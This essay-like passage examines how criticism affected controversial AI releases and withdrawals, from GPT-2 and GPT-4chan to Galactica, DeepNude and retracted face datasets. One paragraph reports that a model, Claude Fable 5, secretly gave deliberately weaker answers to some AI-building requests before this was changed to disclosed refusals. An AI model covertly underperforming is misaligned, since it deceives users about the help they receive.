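Eric Zelikman answered Zhang in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019), and thanked him for comments on the draft. Zelikman feared that people would use the model to fake public support for a cause by producing endless short, varied comments. He also predicted that a copy would appear within months, possibly from a group that wanted "to spite OpenAI". A copy did appear in that time, but what Gokaslan and Cohen said shows little sign of spite, although they wanted to prove OpenAI wrong about how hard the model was to copy.

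Zelikman quotes an OpenAI researcher, Nick Cammarata, who had noticed that people who first wanted to release tended to soften their view after thinking through the benefits and risks. This is one insider's impression, and Cammarata was defending his employer. Zelikman, however, said he had always favored release and had found the case a useful challenge.

### Whether the reaction moved OpenAI

There is no good evidence that the mockery changed what OpenAI did. MIT Technology Review describes OpenAI as changing its position in May, from withholding the full model to releasing it in stages. By November OpenAI was calling staged release its original plan. A staged release partly matches what Zhang had asked for, but OpenAI did not credit him or anyone else with the idea.

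OpenAI said it kept to its staged release plan until November, even though larger models had appeared since August, partly to give future developers a test case of a complete staged release. If it had mainly wanted to stop the jokes, it could easily have cited those larger models as a reason to end the staged release early.

Clark later concluded that the caution had backfired. He thought OpenAI's departure from a norm had encouraged others to build and release similar models, such as the Brown copy, Grover, and Salesforce's CTRL. He suspected there would have been fewer copies if OpenAI had simply published GPT-2, because fewer people would have wanted to "prove us wrong".

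The Brown copy fits this theory reasonably well, but Grover doesn't, because its developers also held back their largest versions at first. A more mundane explanation for the number of copies is that nobody needs to rebuild a model they can download. Clark presents his view as a suspicion, and it would be hard to test.

Clark's other regret, which is easier to check, was that OpenAI had listed several kinds of misuse but run too few experiments to back them up. He thought this made its reasoning harder to trust. For example, OpenAI had studied fake news articles but had no experiment on impersonation. On this view, some of the ridicule was a response to thin evidence, and better evidence should have reduced it.

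### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Clark's new company, Anthropic, tried something close to this idea when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds and exploits software flaws, but refused to release it to the public. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Anthropic instead gave access to about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and other suppliers of critical infrastructure. According to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* (2026), no major developer had called a system too dangerous to release since GPT-2.

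Anthropic offered far more evidence than OpenAI had in 2019. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced 181 working attacks, while Anthropic's previous model had produced two in several hundred attempts. These are Anthropic's own figures, but people outside the company had seen a similar trend. The Linux developer Greg Kroah-Hartman said that AI-written security reports had recently gone from obvious junk to reports he had to take seriously.

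The accusation of marketing returned anyway when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that Anthropic was using fear to sell its model. HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe* (2026), citing Business Insider, reports that he compared this to building a bomb and then offering chosen customers a shelter for $100 million. Altman runs a direct competitor, so his opinion of Anthropic's motives is weak evidence by itself. He also conceded that some very dangerous models would need a different kind of release.

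The terms of access don't settle whether Anthropic's restriction was sincere or a sales tactic, and a restriction can be both sincere and profitable. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, which makes a sales motive seem less likely. But it also planned to charge its partners once the free credits ran out. The programmer Simon Willison, whom The Decoder quotes, thought that calling a model too dangerous to release was a great way to create buzz, but that the caution was probably justified in this case.

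Other critics objected to the company's manner. In *The Myth, the Mythos and the Man* (2026), the technology writer Om Malik pointed out that "mythos" is Greek for a story that people accept without checking, and took the name as a sign that Anthropic wanted to be believed in the same way. His point is witty, but it doesn't address the flaws the model found. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) argued more broadly that warnings about human extinction also advertise the technology's power.

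In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) replied that the leaders of these companies had given the same warnings before they had companies to promote. He also cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would lead to extinction or a similarly severe loss of human control. This is decent evidence that the general fear is sincere, but much weaker evidence about why a company restricts a particular model.

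### Praise, and a change of terms

Restraint also won some praise in 2026. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the industry to coordinate a slowdown. Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed with the call and pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, and that Elon Musk, who owns a rival developer, posted "Dario is right". Anthropic made its commitment before it received this praise, so the praise can't explain it. OpenAI's pledge may show restraint spreading from one company to another, but it concerned who inspects models, not whether to release them.

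In June, Anthropic released a public model of this class, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards. The company had said in April that it meant to make such models widely available once it had developed adequate protections, so the release doesn't show that the jokes worked.

Criticism did, however, change the terms of that release. Without telling users, Fable 5 gave deliberately weaker answers to some requests about building advanced AI. The Batch reports in *Behold Mythos!* (2026) that developers and researchers were furious, and that the policy analyst Dean Ball called the practice "shockingly hostile". Anthropic quickly changed the system to refuse such requests or pass them to a weaker model, and to tell the user either way.

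Besides mocking Anthropic, the angry critics had identified a specific fault that it could fix without giving up the restriction, and it kept the restriction. Some of them were presumably also customers who could take their business elsewhere. That gives a company a commercial reason to respond to even a rude complaint, and it has staff who can pick out the useful objection, whereas a student with a model on his own computer usually has neither the commercial reason nor the staff.

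## What did public condemnation do to people who had already released?

In the summer of 2022, 360 people, most of them AI researchers and engineers, signed a public statement condemning Yannic Kilcher's use of a language model. Kilcher, who has a doctorate in AI and explains research papers on a popular YouTube channel, had trained the model on posts from 4chan and used it to run bots there. By the time the statement appeared, he had switched off the bots and the website hosting the model had blocked it. Any effect the statement had must therefore show in what Kilcher or other people did later.

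### What Kilcher released

Kilcher started from GPT-J, which Leahy's group EleutherAI had published a year earlier. He trained it further on a public collection of posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, where racist and antisemitic abuse is normal, and called the result GPT-4chan. Mellor (2022) reports in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’* that ten bots then posted about 30,000 messages in two 24-hour periods, roughly a tenth of everything on the board. Kilcher did not tell the board's users about the bots. Some guessed that a bot was at work, while others suspected a government agent or a team of people.

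On 3 June Kilcher published a video about "the worst AI ever" and put the model on Hugging Face, a widely used model-sharing site, where anyone could download it. But he kept the bots' code private, offered the records of their conversations only to researchers who contacted him, and warned against deploying the model in its description. Andrey Kurenkov, who reconstructed the affair for The Gradient (2022), thought these precautions fell well short. Kilcher could have asked researchers to email him for the model too.

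Kilcher had also contacted Hugging Face a few weeks before the release. Lewis Tunstall, who worked there, confirmed this and said the company should probably have asked him to wait, because it had not finished building a feature for restricting access to models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote that the company would probably have tried to discourage the 4chan experiment if Kilcher had asked about it. The most likely way to reconcile the two statements is that Kilcher asked about hosting the model and didn't mention the bots.

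Hugging Face could have declined to host the files until the gate was ready. Kilcher might well have agreed to wait, since he later said he would accept any conditions the company wanted. But people had already copied the model by then, so he gave up little by offering.

### How Hugging Face came to block the model

The first criticism on the model's page was polite. Kathryn Cramer, a graduate student at the University of Vermont, posted as KCramer in *Decision to Post* that she could understand training a model on 4chan and testing it, but not letting it post 30,000 unfiltered messages. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher, agreed and added that the model should not be freely available. She proposed a system that medical researchers already use for sensitive data, in which applicants register, describe their project and sign an agreement.

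Oakden-Rayner's message is a good example of respectful engagement because she gave reasons, accepted part of what Kilcher had done and suggested a remedy he could tolerate. It did not persuade him. He replied that the page was the wrong place to discuss the experiment, and asked her for "an actual, concrete instance of harm" that people couldn't cause with other free models.

Delangue explained in the discussion that Hugging Face had debated internally and decided to leave the model up. It had made sure that the video and the model's description carried warnings, and it had disabled the feature for trying the model on the page. He asked for more feedback. Several users then pointed out that people had already downloaded the model more than a thousand times, and said it made little sense to leave it open while the company finished a gate for it. Hugging Face rushed out the gate on 7 June.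 The same day, Delangue told Vice for *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022) that the company had now blocked all downloads. The count had passed 1,400 by then, and other people had posted copies elsewhere.

So reasoned criticism did quickly change a decision, but it was Hugging Face's decision, not Kilcher's. Like Leahy in 2019, the company had asked to hear from critics. It was also dealing with a row on Twitter and calls from journalists, so we can't credit the arguments alone.

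Kilcher responded to the block in a discussion he titled *Conditions for availability*. He asked what he could do to get the model back, said he would accept warnings or registration, and added that Hugging Face was free not to host it. He objected only to some proposed wording, such as a ban on all experiments with people. Another user found his good faith hard to believe, because Kilcher had just tweeted that "AI Ethics people" were "just mad I Rick rolled them". (A Rick roll is an internet prank that tricks people into opening a pop song.) Hugging Face blocked the model indefinitely, saying it could find no licence or gate that would restrict the model to research. Someone, evidently Kilcher, then asked whether the model's page could link to a copy on another site, and was told probably not.

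Hugging Face's leverage got Kilcher to comply without a fight, but it didn't persuade him that the files should be hard to get. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge defended the block partly because of who had imposed it. It argued that a ban is acceptable from an organisation committed to open models, as Hugging Face was, and that OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 didn't meet that standard. If other open-source developers felt the same way, Hugging Face's standing may have made its power easier to accept.

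### Kilcher, his audience and his critics

In public, Kilcher mostly asked for evidence. He told Vice he had heard "vague grandstanding statements about 'harm'" but no instances of it. His critics replied that this was the wrong test. Kurenkov compared his defense to publishing a kit for spreading malicious software and pointing out a few days later that nobody had been hurt yet. Roman Ring, an engineer at DeepMind, thought the bots might have pushed somebody on the board over the edge.

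Kilcher's better question was what his model added to those already available, and the exchange made some progress on it. Kurenkov argued that a model already tuned to produce abuse saves work for anyone who wants to produce it. On 8 June, in public and in the middle of the quarrel, Kilcher made the small concession that the effect of more information "is never exactly zero", though he doubted that it was significant here.

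They also disagreed about whether the model had any scientific value. Kilcher stressed that it scored slightly higher than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Kurenkov pointed out that on the test's multiple-choice version, all these models did worse than random guessing, so a model could improve its score just by forgetting things and answering more randomly. Kilcher said he had meant to show that the test was flawed.

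Some of the criticism was personal. Kurenkov himself had asked on Twitter whether the release was "a bit... edgelord", meaning a pose meant to shock. Os Keyes, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, told Vice that some people want to be edgy "out of an insecure need for attention". Kilcher received polite arguments, rude arguments and plain insults within the same few days, often about the same point, so nobody can tell from his replies how each affected him.

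He also received a lot of support. The video drew 143,000 views within about ten days and became the fifth most watched on his channel, although he ran no advertising on it. Users of Reddit's machine learning forum and of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, were mostly favourable. One supporter on Twitter hoped that "safety people" would not bully independent researchers into silence. For someone with an audience like this, condemnation by academics comes with support from other people and may even attract more viewers.

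Oakden-Rayner received more abuse than Kilcher did after their argument. Strangers sent her transphobic and other hateful messages, which Kilcher condemned. She presented the messages as an example of the harm people face for speaking out about unethical conduct in AI. If critics can expect this, some of the more careful ones will presumably stay out of the next dispute and leave it to people who enjoy a fight.

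### The statement

Percy Liang and Rob Reich, a computer scientist and a political scientist at Stanford, published *Condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan* on 21 June, two weeks after Hugging Face had blocked the downloads. Their statement therefore could not have influenced that decision, which the company made under pressure from its own users and from Twitter.

Liang and Reich (2022) condemned Kilcher's use of his model to post abuse while hiding that a bot was writing it, but they did not ask him to do anything. They allowed that someone could have a reasonable case for training a model on toxic speech, for example to detect it. They wrote that the AI community lacked norms for developing and deploying large models responsibly, but that its members must still condemn clearly irresponsible practices. They were writing mainly for other researchers, so their statement could achieve its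 purpose even if Kilcher never changed his mind.

The statement is milder than much of what Kilcher had read on Twitter. Liang and Reich gave reasons, criticized his actions, and didn't insult him. But they named him, wrote that his actions "deserve censure", and collected signatures from some of the most prominent people in his field, including Yoshua Bengio. Such a statement probably feels a lot like a personal attack to the person it names.

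Dustin Tran, a senior researcher at Google Brain, objected on these grounds. He opposed the unrestricted release of the model, but Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* quotes him as saying that a condemnation letter against one independent researcher "smells of unnecessary pitchfork behaviour", and that there must be more civil and actionable ways to respond. Oakden-Rayner and Cramer had tried a civil approach two weeks earlier and Kilcher had dismissed it, which weakens Tran's complaint about civility. His request for something actionable was stronger, because the bots were gone, the main copy was offline, and the signatories proposed no rule that the next person could follow.

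Kurenkov signed, although he had written earlier that month that he hoped his own essay would not lead to more criticism of Kilcher on Twitter. He had also argued that criticising someone who expected or wanted the controversy does that person little good, but that it can still help everyone else understand the problem. Antonis Papasavva, first author of the paper that had published the 4chan posts Kilcher used, signed too. His signature makes sense if the norm covers deploying a model and not studying hateful text, though the statement gives little guidance on how to tell the two apart.

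Vee (2022), in *Automated Trolling*, doubted that the norm would reach the people who needed it. The signatories came mostly from universities and technology companies, whereas the tools Kilcher used were free to thousands or perhaps millions of hobbyists. She asked whether an "AI community" exists at all, and who would write its rules. Kilcher had made a similar point when he told Vice that he was a YouTuber, not an academic. A norm that works through reputation affects only people who care what its enforcers think of them.

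There is hardly any evidence on whether the statement influenced others. Years later, another developer published two language models trained on 4chan posts, again on Hugging Face. The announcement, *GPT4chan Series Release*, says that nobody had made a serious attempt for a long time after Kilcher's, and that the new training data leaves out the "politically incorrect" board. Both points would fit a norm that held for a while and still had some force. But the long gap would fit a lack of interest equally well, and the developer may have chosen the other boards as a matter of taste.

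### What Kilcher did afterwards

In The Verge's *YouTuber trains AI bot on 4chan’s pile o’ bile with entirely predictable results* (2022), Kilcher said that if he had to criticise himself, it would mostly be for starting the project at all. He thought he could spend his time on things with equal impact and a "much more positive community-outcome", and he said he would do so from then on.

He said this around 8 June, so the statement of 21 June can't have prompted it. By then he had faced several days of criticism and lost the Hugging Face page, and either may have contributed. It was also an easy thing to say to a reporter in the middle of a scandal. In the same interview he maintained that the bots had done little harm.

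His later work was consistent with the promise. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, Kilcher led OpenAssistant, a project in which volunteers wrote and rated conversations so that anyone could train a similar assistant. In an interview for the Super Data Science Podcast's *OpenAssistant* (2023), he played down his part, calling himself "mostly the noisemaker". Hugging Face sponsored the project and Tunstall contributed to it, so the company was working with him within a year of blocking his model. His Hugging Face profile lists three models, and GPT-4chan is the only language model among them trained to reproduce abuse.

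He had dropped this kind of stunt, but he had not come round to the people who objected to it. In the same interview he said that "doomers" and "forever criticizers" gain clout from extreme opinions, and that pointing out flaws in language models is a way to get clicks and money. ChatGPT had also given open-source developers an obvious goal, which he might have pursued whatever had happened in June.

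Hugging Face, which later collaborated with him, had used its power over him more bluntly than anyone else. But it had also apologised for slow replies, explained its reasons and left the discussion pages open. The block may have achieved what the company wanted, while the courtesy preserved the relationship.

### Kosinski and Wang

Two other people carried on after public condemnation of their releases, one of them with far better academic credentials for his project than Kilcher had. In September 2017 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University posted *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation from facial images*. Given photographs of two men from a dating site, one gay and one straight, their program picked out the gay man 81% of the time. With women, it was right 71% of the time. Wang and Kosinski presented the result as a warning that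 governments and companies could use existing methods to expose people's sexual orientation.

Within days, GLAAD and the Human Rights Campaign, two American LGBTQ advocacy groups, jointly denounced the study as dangerous and flawed. The Human Rights Campaign's research director called it junk science and urged Stanford to distance itself from it. The two groups also said they had raised their concerns in a call with the researchers several months earlier and nobody had followed up. If so, a private conversation had already failed before the public condemnation did. But this is only one side's account, and little is known about the tone of the call.

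In notes published online, Wang and Kosinski replied that the results had disturbed them and that they had thought for a long time about whether to publish. They had decided that people needed to know about a risk they might already be facing. They said they hoped they were wrong, but that it would take science to show it. The *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, which had accepted the paper before the uproar, reviewed the project's ethics again and went ahead with publication in early 2018.

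Kosinski kept working on the subject. In 2021 he published a study in *Scientific Reports* that predicted political orientation from the photographs of more than a million people. In 2024 he, Wang and Poruz Khambatta published another in *American Psychologist*, using pictures of expressionless faces and controlling for how people present themselves.

That last detail matters because Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Margaret Mitchell and Alexander Todorov had argued that the program in the 2017 paper might be picking up glasses, make-up, beards and camera angles rather than anything about the face itself. The 2024 study looks like an answer to that kind of objection, even though it concerns politics. If so, specific scientific criticism influenced how Kosinski did his research, but neither it nor the denunciations persuaded him to stop.

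In 2013, four years before the uproar, Kosinski co-wrote a well-known paper showing that Facebook likes could predict sexual orientation, political views and other private traits. He was already publishing uncomfortable predictions as a warning about privacy, so condemnation isn't needed to explain why he continued.

### Hartford's models

Developers usually train chatbots to refuse certain requests. In the spring of 2023 Eric Hartford, a software engineer who then worked at Microsoft, began publishing versions of open models without this training, with "uncensored" in their names. A supporter wrote on Reddit's forum for people who run language models at home that one Hugging Face user had harassed Hartford over the first of these models and had tried to get it removed and him fired. The supporter called on the forum's members to support Hartford.

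Complaining to Hartford's employer was an attempt to pressure him, but the models stayed online. He explained his reasons in *Uncensored Models*, an essay he published that May. He argued that the refusals in popular models reflect one culture's politics and get in the way of legitimate uses such as writing fiction, and that a program running on his own computer should do what he asks. He said people who wanted restrictions could add their own. In the descriptions of his models, he compared them to knives and cars and told users they were responsible for how they used them.

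He published larger models of the same kind within weeks and later started a long-running series called Dolphin. He also gained a following, and that summer he received a grant from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

The complaint, as Hartford's supporters described it, contained a threat and little argument. There were better arguments, such as that a model without refusals also helps people who want to harass others or commit fraud. Hartford anticipated some of them in his essay and wasn't persuaded, which suggests that a polite version of the complaint would also have failed. But nobody with any standing among open-source developers seems to have tried a long private conversation with him like the one Leahy had in 2019.

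### Did condemnation harden them?

One could read these cases as showing that condemnation backfires. Kilcher mocked his critics at the height of the criticism, and Hartford released more models in response to an attempt to get him fired. Psychologists call the urge to do what one is told not to do "reactance" and have tested it in experiments. It probably affects some people who publish AI models.

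But in all three cases the release came before the condemnation, so condemnation can't have caused it. Hardening would show only if people acted more defiantly afterwards than they had before. Kilcher had criticised AI ethics researchers in videos and on Twitter before he built GPT-4chan, and Kurenkov found messages on Kilcher's public chat server indicating that Kilcher had to some extent expected their reaction. Afterwards Kilcher said he would mostly criticise his own decision to start the project, and he moved on to one that few people objected to. Kosinski did much the same kind of work before and after. Hartford is the most likely of the three to have hardened, because his output grew after the complaint, but he had only just started and was probably going to make larger models anyway.

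The other reading, which explains more of the evidence, is that people who release their work despite expecting condemnation are the ones who mind it least. GLAAD and the Human Rights Campaign say they had warned Kosinski and Wang in advance. Kilcher put "the worst AI ever" in the title of his video, and Hartford advertised the feature that people would object to. Someone who dreaded the disapproval of researchers or campaigners would probably not have chosen these projects, let alone these names.

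Condemnation may mainly affect people who watched what happened to Kilcher and quietly decided not to try something similar. If so, the public cases understate its effect, just as they leave out the private emails that worked. Some of the people deterred may have had good projects, such as a model for detecting hate speech.

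## When has criticism led people to withdraw AI work?

Kilcher, Kosinski and Hartford kept defending what they had released, and a hosting site had to take GPT-4chan's files offline. Others have withdrawn their work, some within days. Well-known withdrawals between 2019 and 2025 involved an app, an online demo, two papers and three datasets. Critics were harsh in most of these cases. But an employer, publisher or platform usually had some power over the outcome too, so it is hard to say how much the harshness achieved.

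### DeepNude and Galactica

On 26 June 2019 Samantha Cole, a reporter at Vice's technology site Motherboard, wrote about DeepNude, an app that turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a realistic nude. An anonymous programmer who called himself Alberto had trained it on thousands of pictures of naked women, and it worked only on women. The paid version cost $50. He had shut the app down by the next afternoon. Cole (2019) reports in *Creator of DeepNude, App That Undresses Photos of Women, Takes It Offline* that he promised to release no further versions and to let nobody else use it.

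Much of the reaction was furious. The BBC's *App that can remove women's clothes from images shut down* quotes a campaigner who called the app "terrifying". AFP's *'DeepNude' app to 'undress' women shut down after furor* (2019) quotes a critic who said it indulged the fantasies of "pathetic men". The Next Web's *Deepnudes developer shuts it down, but the damage is done* (2019) called building such an app "an act of hate", though Alberto had already shut the app down.

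Alberto told Cole by email on the Wednesday that, before the uproar, he had asked himself whether the app could hurt someone. He had concluded that anyone could do the same in Photoshop after a few hours of tutorials, and that somebody would build such a tool eventually. A day later he wrote that the probability of misuse was too high. Nothing in his statement suggests that a critic had given him a new argument, but his audience had become much larger. He said he had expected to sell a few copies a month, but the app went viral and the traffic crashed his server.

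He may have changed his mind about the consequences, since an app with a huge audience will do more harm than one with a few customers. But he also predicted that copies would circulate, and said "we don't want to be the ones to sell it." Someone who withdraws an app but expects the harm to happen anyway is probably thinking about his own part in it, and public disgust may well lead people to think that way. There is no sign that a host, an employer or a court forced him to stop.

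That makes DeepNude the best example of harsh criticism working without leverage. But it isn't a very good guide to dual-use work, because the app had hardly any legitimate purpose and Alberto gave up defending it as soon as many people objected. A developer who believed in his tool, as Hartford did, might have held out much longer. Poynter (2019) reported in mid-July, after the shutdown, that the code was still available on a popular code-hosting site.

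Meta took down Galactica almost as quickly, but the model's best-known defender, Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, conceded nothing. Meta had trained the language model on 48 million scientific articles and released it in November 2022 with a public online demo. LeCun promised that it would write a paper with relevant references and formulas from a short prompt.

According to *Meta released and quickly withdrew a demo of its Galactica language model*, Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, warned that Galactica produced scientific papers that looked authoritative but were badly wrong. In Motherboard's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because It's Broken and Terrible*, the computer scientist Willie Agnew points out that queries such as "racism" and "AIDS" returned no results. Other people made jokes, but the critics also supplied a good deal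 of evidence that anyone could check by typing into the demo.

Within three days the team thanked the community for its feedback and said it had "paused the demo for now," without saying why. *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) calls it hard to imagine that the comments and jokes had no influence, and the timing supports this. LeCun tweeted that it was no longer possible to "have some fun by casually misusing it," and added, "Happy?" *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism* (2022) reports that he also approvingly shared a post suggesting that people like the AI critic Gary Marcus had caused the removal by abusing the model.

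The critics evidently hadn't persuaded LeCun, and Meta withdrew less than it seemed to. The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022) reports that the models remained available to researchers. According to ADM+S, an Australian research centre, anyone could still use the code. A company can quickly take down an embarrassing web page without changing its policy on publishing models.

### Two papers that critics wanted stopped

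In two further cases, researchers had announced their work but not yet formally published it. In 2020 Harrisburg University in Pennsylvania said that some of its researchers could predict whether someone was a criminal from a picture of their face. Legal IT Insider's *Heavyweight AI research group says using biometric data to predict criminality* quotes the university's claim of "80 percent accuracy and with no racial bias". The university said the paper would appear in a book from the scientific publisher Springer Nature.

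On 23 June the Coalition for Critical Technology, a group of natural scientists, social scientists and technicians, published an open letter to Springer, according to Filter's *Abolitionist Scientists Challenge Crime Prediction Software Research*. The letter soon had more than 1,000 signatures, according to VentureBeat's *Letter decrying predictive criminality AI research paper passes 1000 signatures*. The coalition argued that criminal records partly reflect how police and courts treat people of colour, so a program that learns from them will learn the same bias. It concluded that nobody could build an unbiased predictor of criminality. It asked Springer to drop the paper and condemn such work, and asked all publishers to refuse similar studies.

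The letter was severe, but the coalition gave reasons and aimed it at an organisation that could refuse to publish. Springer then tweeted that it would not publish the paper, though the letter may not have been the reason. Springer also said it had "at no time" accepted the paper, according to Optalitix's *Concerns Rise Over AI Racial Bias as Facial Recognition “Predicts Criminality”*. MyJoyOnline's *Facial recognition to predict criminals sparks row over AI bias* cites a report that reviewers had rejected it. If they did so before the letter came out, the signatories were asking for something that had already happened.

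The researchers' own conduct is better evidence that criticism had some influence. The university took down its press release "at the request of the faculty involved" and said the researchers were updating the paper "to address concerns". This suggests they intended to revise the work and try again, not that they had accepted that nobody should do it.

The order of events is clearer in the University of Zurich case. Over four months, a team there tested whether AI could change people's minds on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Bots wrote 1,783 comments without the users' knowledge, according to The Decoder. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* describes how the bots posed in some comments as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor, and a Black man opposed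 to Black Lives Matter.

The forum's volunteer moderators first filed an ethics complaint with the university. The university warned the principal investigator but stood by its approval of the study, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The moderators went public on 26 April 2025. They argued that publishing the results would encourage other researchers to experiment on online communities without asking. The researchers replied that their findings would help people defend themselves against AI manipulation.

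Reddit's chief legal officer then called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and announced formal legal demands. About three days after the moderators' post, the university said that the researchers had decided not to publish, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

The researchers formally had the final say, since the ethics committee could only give advice. But within those few days they faced a reasoned objection from the moderators, angry press coverage and a threat from a large company's lawyers, in addition to their employer's warning. The complaint to the university hadn't been enough, so the publicity or the legal threat probably made the difference, although the team may also have needed time to think.

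Dropping the paper did little to keep the findings secret. A summary of the results is still online, and The Decoder noted that if the researchers had wanted to alert the public to AI persuasion, they had probably succeeded. But the moderators' argument was about incentives. Researchers have less reason to run a study without consent if they can't publish it, even if the findings leak.

### DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M

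In March 2014 a team at Duke University used eight cameras to film around 2,000 people walking across campus. Two years later the team put more than two million frames online as DukeMTMC, so other researchers could test software that tracks people from one camera to the next.

Adam Harvey, a Berlin-based artist, and the technologist Jules LaPlace investigated who was using such datasets. The Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students’ faces* (2019) reports that they found 143 citations of DukeMTMC from China and 57 from the United States. The Chinese users included two military academies and four companies that have supplied face recognition to the police. The *Financial Times* published its own investigation of face datasets, which mentioned Duke's.

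The press coverage led Duke's institutional review board, which approves research on people, to examine the project. The board had approved recording in a defined indoor space, with the data available only on request, but the team had filmed outdoors and posted everything on a public website. Duke took the site down on 25 April 2019. Carlo Tomasi, the professor who had supervised the work, apologised in the student newspaper that June. He wrote that he had never worked on facial recognition but took full responsibility for his mistakes.

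Harvey and LaPlace were mainly worried about surveillance, which many computer vision researchers might have argued about for years. The breach of protocol gave Duke a reason to act without settling that argument. It is also unclear how much choice Tomasi had once Duke, his employer, had found the breach. He apologized after the decision, though his apology may well have been sincere.

Microsoft had meanwhile removed MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of more than ten million images of about 100,000 people. Harvey pointed out that Microsoft's "celebrities" included people who simply worked online, and that some were outspoken critics of the technology the company was using their faces to build. Roberts (2019), in *Microsoft Removes Face Recognition Photos Amid Privacy Controversy*, reports that the company removed the dataset quietly. Microsoft told the *Financial Times* that the research challenge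 was over and, in a statement reproduced by Futurism, that the site had been run by an employee who had since left.

Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, count this removal as a retraction anyway, and they are probably right. It came only days after the second of two critical reports, and researchers don't usually delete a dataset because a competition has ended. But a company that denies responding to criticism gives other people no reason to stop using the data.

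### Tiny Images

Antonio Torralba, Rob Fergus and Bill Freeman, who introduced the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset in 2006, were much more candid. They had collected its pictures automatically by searching the internet for tens of thousands of nouns. Other researchers had cited their paper more than 1,700 times by 2020, according to *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020).

That summer Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane released *Large image datasets* (2020), an audit of several such collections. They found that Tiny Images had racist and misogynistic slurs among its labels and included photographs taken up women's skirts. Nearly 2,000 images were labeled with the N-word, according to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*.

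The Register's *MIT apologizes, permanently pulls offline huge dataset* (2020) reports that the creators took the dataset offline on Monday 29 June, after a reporter alerted them to the audit. They apologised, asked other researchers to stop using the collection and delete their copies, and said they would not put it back. According to Gizmodo, they did not repair it because nobody could check so many tiny pictures by hand.

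Prabhu and Birhane sharply criticized the whole field, writing that all curators "need to be held accountable for what they create," but they treated individual curators fairly. They acknowledged that the team behind ImageNet, another large image collection, was still working to improve it. When they found an identifiable person in one dataset, they emailed the example to its curator because they feared that a public discussion would draw attention to the people in the pictures.

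Of these withdrawals, Tiny Images is the one that evidence most plausibly caused. The creators could confirm the slurs in minutes, and their statement accepted the auditors' main point. A reporter's call also puts pressure on people, because they know a story is coming, but there is no sign that MIT ordered the removal. The creators were also giving up a 14-year-old dataset that had already brought them most of the credit it ever would.

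They withdrew the whole dataset, although the auditors had recommended removing only the offensive categories, according to *Automating Ambiguity* (2022). ImageNet's team planned a similar removal after judging 1,593 of its 2,832 categories of people potentially offensive. When Birhane, Prabhu and a colleague audited LAION-400M, an even larger collection of images and text, they argued against retraction, calling it "the path of least resistance" in *Multimodal datasets* (2021). They asked the creators to keep the data open to researchers under a stricter licence. Once a dataset is gone, outsiders can no longer study how it affected the models trained on it. Critics who ask for a dataset to be repaired may still see it deleted, because deletion is less work.

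### How people kept using the withdrawn data

Harvey warned in the Financial Times article *Microsoft quietly deletes largest public face recognition data set* (2019) that "you can’t make a data set disappear." Peng and colleagues tested this by looking at 1,393 papers that cited DukeMTMC or datasets and models derived from it, and 1,404 that did the same for MS-Celeb-1M. They read about a fifth of each group to see which papers had used the data.

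In this sample, papers published in 2020 used DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times and MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times. Multiplying by five gives roughly 365 and 270 uses in the first full year after the takedowns. Peng and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds because they could not find every derivative and did not look at use outside published research.

They argue that a retraction can work by cutting off access to the data or by making clear to researchers that they should no longer use it. The Duke and MS-Celeb-1M retractions did neither. They could not find the original Duke recordings, but two derived datasets containing Duke's images were still available. For MS-Celeb-1M, they found the original on file-sharing sites, along with five derived datasets and 20 software repositories offering models trained on it. Microsoft had allowed only non-commercial research, yet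 developers had released 18 such repositories under licences that permit commercial use.

Duke's old page returned an error and Microsoft's showed filler text, so visitors to either page got no explanation. Tomasi had explained himself in a student newspaper, which few computer vision researchers in other countries would have seen. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) notes that in three of six prominent retractions, including these two, the creators gave no reason when they removed the data.

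In *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan counted 135 papers that used Duke's data after the takedown, at least 116 of them through a derived dataset. The most popular was DukeMTMC-ReID, a set of cropped pictures for recognising the same pedestrian on different cameras. Someone who downloaded it from another group's page might never have visited Duke's site.

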